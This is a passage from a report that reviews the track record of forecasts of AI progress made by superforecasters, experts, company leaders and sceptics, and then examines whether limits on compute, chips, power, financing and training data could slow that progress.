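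Hypermind's forecasters again put far too little probability on the MMLU score that occurred. Their median forecast for 2023 was 72.5% when Steinhardt publicly pointed out that combining two existing models should already yield 74.2%. This error fits the definition of directional bias unusually well, because the forecasters could have avoided much of it by using public information. Metaculus and Steinhardt forecast well in the same year, which shows that some skill in forecasting AI was possible, though this is limited evidence because it covers only two benchmarks.

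### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

A superforecaster is someone selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. It was unclear whether that skill would carry over to AI. In mid-2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, to make forecasts and try to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

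| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated the scores. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster should assign an average probability of 50% to scores at least as high as those that occur. The experts' average was well below that, and the superforecasters' was even lower. However, all four outcomes depended on language models getting better at reasoning, so they are closer to one or two independent surprises than to four.

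Part of the gap between the groups came from knowledge of recent news. In their first round of forecasts, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their not knowing about Minerva, which had just scored 50.3%. They may have missed it because they ran out of time. Many of the experts probably knew about the result, which would help anyone's forecast regardless of their general judgement about AI.

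Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public who answered the same questions did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

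**Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in green technology.** Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The underestimates of AI progress therefore do not come from a general habit of underestimating technology. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore have come from optimism about their own field, in a period when optimistic forecasts happened to be right.

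**Simple trend extrapolation did at least as well as the forecasters.** Individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula.

This result offers some support for the methods behind the dates of 2026, but less than it first appears to. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and only some of the 38 questions were about AI. Still, the result suggests that forecasters should have a specific reason for departing from a trend.

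### Forecasts since late 2024

The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed made their predictions around the start of 2025. They erred in both directions on programming and cybersecurity, but they got two other measures almost exactly right. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which 1 represents a human expert's result, they predicted 1.1 and the best score was 1.13. They underestimated progress on simple computer use, forecasting 60% when the result was 72.6%, and overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

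Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups' forecasts for the following year were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed a broader group since mid-2025. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. Some superforecasters were in the top 2% of an earlier US government tournament, and the forecasting company Good Judgment certified the others. Members of the public also answer the questions.

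LEAP's early benchmark forecasts underestimated progress. When Todd joined the panel in August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and most members expected less. The median respondent in the earlier survey had expected 40% by the end of 2025, so a better forecast was available at the time. AI reached 94% by September 2026, although Todd had not expected 97% until 2030.

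In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, three more than the 2026 forecast of about two. Earlier models had solved three problems in total, though none had solved more than one. Todd reports a score of 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025, against his personal forecast of 23% for the end of 2026. The two scores may refer to different sets of problems, because the benchmark's questions change, but the forecasts were too low in both cases.

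The clearest evidence of forecasters' errors comes from time horizons. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for the longest 80% time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, AI had passed the public's end-of-year forecast and nearly reached the other two.

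Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean a doubling about every seven months, the long-run rate since 2019. A doubling every four months, the faster rate of recent years, would have given about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. The median expert seems to have expected a return to the slower long-run rate, though perhaps without calculating it.

The same panellists also predicted when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. Even at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to eight hours by September 2027. Both groups' seemingly cautious forecasts therefore implied that growth would fall below that rate, or that longer tasks would be disproportionately hard.

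Forecasts of AI use and revenue were also too low, though by less. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Todd graded five formal forecasts. The outcome fell within the stated range for three of them, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

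### Mathematics and forecasting itself

Almost nobody foresaw how quickly AI would solve open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

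The survey's median of 2054 left some chance of a much earlier date, so it did not rule out what happened. Other forecasters thought early success was unlikely. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution is confirmed. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2030. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who predicted rapid success, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

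Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That expectation was reasonable, and benchmark scores alone could not have settled the question. His error is informative because it concerns original work, which sceptics had often treated as the harder test.

AI's progress at forecasting was also a surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By July 2026, several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own test of predictions about real events, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Some of these systems combine several models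 and search for recent news, so the result applies to whole systems rather than to a model answering alone, but Cowen's estimate was still much closer than Silver's.

Longer-range forecasts can't be checked against outcomes yet, but their revisions are informative. Sarma and colleagues report that between surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. A year of news would not normally justify shifts this large, which suggests that many of the original answers rested on little thought. The shifts are weaker evidence about whether the new dates are right, because a change of wording can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct the framing of one LEAP question after criticism from titotal and others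 in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

LEAP's own panel has moved in the same direction more gradually. In the nine months to spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Forecasts that were too fast

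*AI 2027* is the best-documented example of a forecast that predicted somewhat too fast a pace. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of actual progress from 65% of the scenario's pace to between 70% and 90%. The scenario was then 16 months old, so actual progress was two to five months behind it. A lag of that size is unsurprising because the scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts.

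Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The second figure is the fairer grade because readers saw the published curve. The scenario also predicted that an AI company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI reached that value around October. AI's speedup of research was behind schedule mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its initial size.

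Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted, and the gap widened. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario's authors judged that most of the events it described happened on schedule, and said their prediction that coding systems would begin to work more like employees in 2025 was fairly accurate.

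The same group's August 2026 model erred on the slow side, giving less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR estimated in November. This is evidence that the group's methods are not always biased toward fast progress, but it is only one event and depends on an uncertain estimate. If the true acceleration is near the low end of METR's range, the August model did much better than it appears to from the 4% figure.

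**Company leaders' predictions with deadlines have mostly not come true on time.** AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true. The misses included predictions by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025; by Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025; and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, correctly predicted that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

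The site deliberately collects the loudest claims, so one success in five doesn't show how often such people are right. Its verdicts also depend on wording. For example, it counts Altman's prediction about agents as a miss, although Lifland and Kokotajlo gave themselves credit for a similar one.

Todd is much less critical of company leaders, finding them only slightly too optimistic and suggesting that what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. The two assessments are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a complete miss on a list of deadlines but only a modest error in a forecast of how fast AI is improving. Such claims can therefore help a reader judge whether AI will transform an industry this decade, but they are much less reliable on whether it will happen by December.

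**AI can become good at radiologists' work without reducing their number.** In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. But the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. AI Forecast Ledger grades the claim by employment, and on that measure it clearly failed. The headcount is weaker evidence about the technical half of Hinton's claim, since software can match a doctor at reading scans without replacing the doctor, but following his advice about training would have been a mistake either way.

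### A sceptic's record

The predictions of people who expect AI to fail have been scored less systematically. The most detailed attempt is *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been*, by the programmer Dan Luu, which examines the sceptic Luu had seen cited most often. Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers. Luu reports having no job at an AI company and no particular financial interest in one. In 2022, Luu also reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found them generally wrong.

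In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that the large technology firms were turning to AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit rose from $47 billion to $83 billion. Google's parent company and Microsoft also grew. Luu also criticizes Zitron for relying on an outside estimate of Facebook's user numbers when Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline.

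*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes further examples from the audit. Zitron thought the coding company Cursor would sell cheaply and that even $10 billion was implausible, but it sold for $60 billion in 2026. Zitron also said the AI bubble would burst by the second quarter of 2026. In January 2026, Zitron wrote that models were basically the same as a year before, but the rise in time horizons over that year contradicts this.

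Luu found that most of Zitron's later predictions either could not be tested or were about dates still to come. One of the main open questions is whether AI companies will earn enough to pay for the data centres they have committed to. His failed predictions so far show that Zitron is a poor guide, but they are weak evidence about sceptics as a group, because Luu chose him for being widely cited, and people may cite a writer more for confidence than for accuracy. Nick Heer, another writer Tsai quotes, complains that the press overlooks more careful critics.

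### How the groups compare

Todd ranks company leaders as the most accurate forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026, followed by AI experts, with superforecasters and the public least accurate. The ranking is useful but rough, because company leaders choose what to predict and rarely give probabilities, while panellists give numerical answers to fixed questions. Comparisons are much more reliable when the groups answered the same questions.

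On the tournament questions from 2022, experts clearly did better on AI than superforecasters. Steinhardt's 2023 ranking was similar, with Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd tied for first, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters, and then Hypermind. By spring 2026, the difference between experts and superforecasters had largely disappeared. Superforecasters then expected slightly faster growth in time horizons than experts did, and an eight-hour horizon two years sooner. They may have expected slower progress earlier more because they were unfamiliar with AI than because of a fixed habit of mind.

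"Experts" also covers people with very different records, including the researchers who gave a median of 2054 for a famous mathematical problem. In 2022, Steinhardt thought, based on informal conversations, that AI researchers would do worse than professional forecasters, but he changed his mind after seeing the tournament's numbers. Writing down a probability, with a small reward for accuracy, may have made the experts more careful. Better-informed experts may also have been more willing to take part.

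These comparisons don't show whose long-range views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100.

### How much the record can show

The dozens of scored questions provide few independent tests. Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 tournament covered two of the same benchmarks over overlapping years. Todd's scores, the LEAP results and the revenue figures all come from one period of rapid growth in 2025 and 2026. That leaves at most three separate periods, and unbiased forecasters would underestimate progress in all three one time in eight. The size of the misses and the cases in which forecasters overlooked information that was already public are stronger evidence of bias than the number of misses.

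Benchmarks also make large upward surprises more likely than large downward ones. The best score on record can't fall, so if it is 7%, a forecast of 12.7% can be too high by only about 6 points but too low by more than 80. This helps explain why the misses were so large, but not why outcomes exceeded the median so often. A well-calibrated median should be too low only half the time.

The direction of the errors may also depend on which questions were asked. Most of the big misses were on mathematics, programming and exams, where a computer can mark the answers. The one benchmark in Steinhardt's first contest that tested resistance to deliberate deception improved more slowly than forecasters expected. With more questions about reliability, or about work without a clear right answer, the errors might be less one-sided. Overall hit rates don't show whether forecasters expected too much progress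 or too little. For example, the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded 59 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2024 and found only how many were correct (31), partly correct (8) and wrong (20).

Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect by late 2026. This was fairly easy to predict because large economies seldom change much in two years. People who expected rapid AI progress made the same prediction as people who did not, so its accuracy gives little help in choosing between the two groups. Revenue, which depends on individual firms, was much harder to predict.

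The answers to the next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament are due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

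## Limits of chips, power and money

The best-developed technical argument that AI progress will fall below its past trend is that growth in compute, the calculation used to train, test and run AI systems, will slow. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of that growth came from higher spending, which cannot outgrow the economy for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. At its recent growth rate of 70% a year, that investment would exceed today's world output in about nine years, or in about seven if it doubled every year.

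Growth in spending therefore has to slow at some point. Forecasters disagree about when that will happen and how much it would slow AI progress.

### How compute growth sets the pace

Whitfill and colleagues built a small model of the link between compute and progress. In it, the 50% time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency *A* of the algorithms:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

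Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms is therefore worth as much as doubling the compute. Efficiency improves when researchers test new ideas, and those tests also need compute. If *E* is the compute that goes into experiments, then

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^λ / *A*^β

Here *k* is a constant, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *E* stayed the same, growth in efficiency would gradually fade as *A* rose. For efficiency to keep growing steadily, *E*^λ must rise as fast as *A*^β, so *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that efficiency settles into this pattern within months.

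The last step concerns the function *F*. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this can happen only if each 1% rise in *A* × *C* lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage, γ. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the result is

growth rate of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to compute's. If compute growth halves, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, a seven-month doubling time for the horizon becomes 14 months.

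Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth stays close to the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would reach the same milestone seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer for harder targets because more of the remaining growth comes after the slowdown begins.

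The first of those dates already looks much too late. By November 2026 the 50% horizon was about 40 hours, only two doublings short of a working month. Even if each doubling took 14 months, AI would reach a working month in spring 2029. It would take until 2033 only if each doubling took three years. The 80% horizon was on track for about six hours at the end of 2026, nearly five doublings short of a working month. Those doublings would take until mid-2028 at the recent rate and until mid-2032 at 14 months each. A compute slowdown late in the decade would therefore matter most for reliable work on long projects.

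### Testing the model

If the model is right, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for AI models that share the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute.

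The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the share to 95%, but a curve that flattens as compute grows fitted better, at 97%. If returns do diminish this way, a compute slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years rather than two. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive, because it covers only two model families.

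The model assumes a fixed ratio between growth in computing power and growth in the time horizon, which doesn't fit recent history. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is close to the usual rate, but the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to about four. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that progress may depend less on total compute than people had thought. If the faster progress came instead from an expansion of reasoning training that took little compute, the old ratio could return once that expansion ends.

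### Research labour as a substitute for compute

The model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts would fail if one began.

Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly. In a version where labour has two-thirds of the weight in research and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AIs that do research could make a much larger difference. With the same figures, total research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to fully offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. The tenfold labour speedup that Cotra inferred for Anthropic would cover about 19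 months of that shortfall, after which the speedup would have to keep rising.

METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which is evidence against strict proportionality between compute growth and AI progress. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check the analysis behind that finding because it is redacted.

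Training compute is also only part of a company's total compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Under a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. When Tadepalli uses this formula to count the extra compute, AI's estimated share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

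An incentive is weaker evidence than a measurement, but Anthropic certainly had more compute to give. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. If Tadepalli is right that AI researchers need a growing supply of chips to be useful, a compute slowdown would hold them back too.

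Researchers disagreed about this before METR's report. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note, found the bottleneck objection unconvincing. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gave much more weight to shortages of experimental compute and real-world data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scale. If so, progress that seems to come from better algorithms partly depends on more compute.

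If growth in compute slowed, AI progress would probably slow by a smaller proportion, as long as AI's contribution to research kept growing. How much smaller is very uncertain, because no leading company has yet had to work with slow compute growth.

### Chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026.

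OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Together they used perhaps 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In a scenario from Epoch AI, they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. It would reach a limit sooner if Google, Meta and xAI were expanding as well. After reaching that limit, the leading companies could grow no faster than the chip supply, unless investment more than doubled every year.

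This limit would probably arrive around the end of the decade and would have only a mild effect on its own. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a seven-month doubling time lengthens to just under nine months if compute growth falls from fourfold to threefold, and to 10.6 months if it falls to 2.5-fold. Progress would slow drastically only if the chip supply itself grew much more slowly.

Chips were already scarce in 2026. The price of renting them rose about 30% in the first months of the year, and Anthropic rented an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. More efficient use relieves part of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The extra capacity helps companies serve customers and run AI systems that do research, but the estimate isn't evidence of a similar gain in training.

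### Electricity and data centres

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four possible limits on training: power, chips, data, and the unavoidable delays between steps of a calculation. It concluded that the computation used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used. Power would limit growth first, followed by chip production.

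A training run of that size would need about 6 gigawatts (GW) of power, compared with the average of a little over 20 GW that all data centres in the United States were using. It would involve 5,000 times as much calculation as training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B but only about 200 times as much power, because the chips would be more efficient, the arithmetic less precise and the training longer.

Companies can get around a shortage of power by splitting a training run between sites on different grids. They can also shift power between training, experiments and serving customers, which each take roughly a third of it, by Epoch AI's estimate. The equipment to supply the power would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the electricity. Getting it in time is harder, because new gas or solar plants would take three to five years from the decision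 to build.

PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported a second Epoch AI projection, made in April 2025. If trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. The table compares both projections with later figures.

| Measure | Projection | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030 | 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025 |
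| Largest single campus | 1–5 GW by 2030 | 1.1 GW |
| Power available to the best-supplied US company | About 10 GW by 2030 | OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and expects more than 10 GW in 2027 |
| Cost of the leading supercomputer | $200 billion in June 2030 | $35 billion |

Construction has kept up with the projections so far. Grok 4 used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, so training compute grew almost exactly fourfold a year. At that rate, training runs would reach the projected size in late 2029. It is hard to tell whether this growth has continued in 2026, because companies now disclose much less about training. OpenAI expects to reach the power projected for 2030 about three years early, but its plan covers all its sites and may slip.

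Predictions of an earlier slowdown have done worse. An older report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that growth in compute would slow and that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to fully make up for it. In September 2025 Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that a slowdown was likely soon, because bigger projects take longer to build and investors unsure of their returns will want to see results from one stage before they pay for the next.

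A year later there was no clear sign of this. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic shortened the wait by having several developers build at five sites at once. The argument about lead times may still prove right, because it depends on projects becoming larger than those of 2026.

Epoch AI gives an earlier date for a different limit, the length of a training run. Runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and beyond nine months they stop making economic sense. Runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so the compute used in the largest runs could then grow more slowly unless companies used more chips at once. Companies' total compute would not fall, because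 chips that finish one run can start another.

Training data could also run short, although Epoch AI's 2024 estimates put that limit beyond the power limit in most cases.

### Revenue and borrowing

The companies that build most of the data centres can no longer easily pay for faster growth from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, to increase spending further, they would have to earn more, draw on reserves or raise money from outside investors.

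Anthropic is the best-studied test of whether investors are willing to fund AI compute. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion building programme, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of loans behind the programme. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for TPU systems, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. They lent another $15.2 billion for five data centres totalling 1.43 GW.

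Much of this money came with guarantees from suppliers. Broadcom agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Only $4.5 billion of the chip loans, or 13%, had no Broadcom guarantee. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on that part, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest, though that part would also be repaid last.

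Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026. It is less certain for slower-growing companies, and the next deals will have to be far larger. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 GW by 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips alone would cost up to $700 billion. The guarantees also concentrate risk, because one developer's failure would cause losses for the companies that supply its competitors.

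### What a collapse in investment would do

Some forum writers expect money to run out before chips or power do. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, it would take until about 2050 to repeat the growth in training compute expected this decade. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) makes a related argument against pausing AI, that progress depends on Moore's Law and on rising investment, which in turn depends on momentum. wolajacy argues that investors are easily frightened, as they were by the crisis over Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, in November 2026, and that progress would be hard to restart once they lost confidence.

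Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to slow, although it forecasts that growth will continue until 2030.

The main reply is that revenue is rising fast enough to justify the spending. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in early 2026, which Todd thought could not last because there was not enough compute to meet demand. But OpenAI and Anthropic together had only about $100 billion in annualised revenue in July, roughly a tenth of worldwide AI investment. If their revenue grows fourfold a year and investment grows 70%, revenue catches up in under three years. If revenue growth falls to 2.5-fold, it takes six years. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because much of the investment serves other businesses, such as advertising and cloud services. Still, it shows that the case for continued investment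 depends on several more years of exceptional growth.

A second reply is that getting the same result from AI keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Existing chips can therefore do more useful work each year. Lower prices support further investment only if customers buy enough extra to make up for them. Customers appeared to be doing so in May 2026, when Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing much faster than the capacity to meet it.

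Progress would also continue for some time if investment merely stopped growing. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year. If annual spending had stayed at its 2025 level, the stock would have grown about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons would then grow a little over half as fast as before in the first year, and a little over a third as fast by the third.

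If a collapse left only the 30% yearly improvement in chips, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about three years, unless AI researchers could make up the difference.

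## Claims that current methods will stop working

Chips, power and money limit how much companies can spend on training. Since at least 2022, some researchers have argued that, apart from these limits, extra spending will soon stop producing better models because current methods lack something essential or are about to run out of something they need.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Developers then refine how it behaves, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Since late 2024, the best models have also reasoned at run time, writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

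Current methods can have a real weakness that doesn't slow progress, because developers may find a way around it. So if a predicted slowdown doesn't happen, the critic may still have been right about the weakness.

### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus made the best-known claim of this kind in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). He argued that deep learning recognises patterns and would keep failing on cases unlike its training examples. When he and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about someone adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, the model had the person drink it and die. Marcus also argued that scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size or data and how well it predicts words, were only observations and might not last. He said larger models were already showing little improvement on reasoning, common sense and truthfulness, so deep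 learning might be approaching diminishing returns. He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules that ordinary software follows.

If returns had been diminishing, larger models should soon have stopped improving on tests of reasoning. Less than four months later, Google's Minerva made an unexpectedly large gain in competition mathematics. Minerva was a large language model with extra training on mathematical text, so the gain came from the methods Marcus doubted.

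Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. That claim is harder to test, because developers did not rely on scaling alone. Some of what they added resembles Marcus's remedy. For example, a model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is a neural network using symbol manipulation, although the network itself is still deep learning. The prediction of an early slowdown was wrong, but the weakness on unfamiliar cases was real, and developers have only partly overcome it.

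### Running out of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the total stock of public text written by people. The first version forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026. A later revision forecast that training sets would grow to the size of the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

There are signs that training text is becoming scarce. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that AI companies are buying old books in single orders of up to a million, and describes a fivefold rise in booksellers' sales within months. The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese makes up 1.3% of the world's web content, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*.

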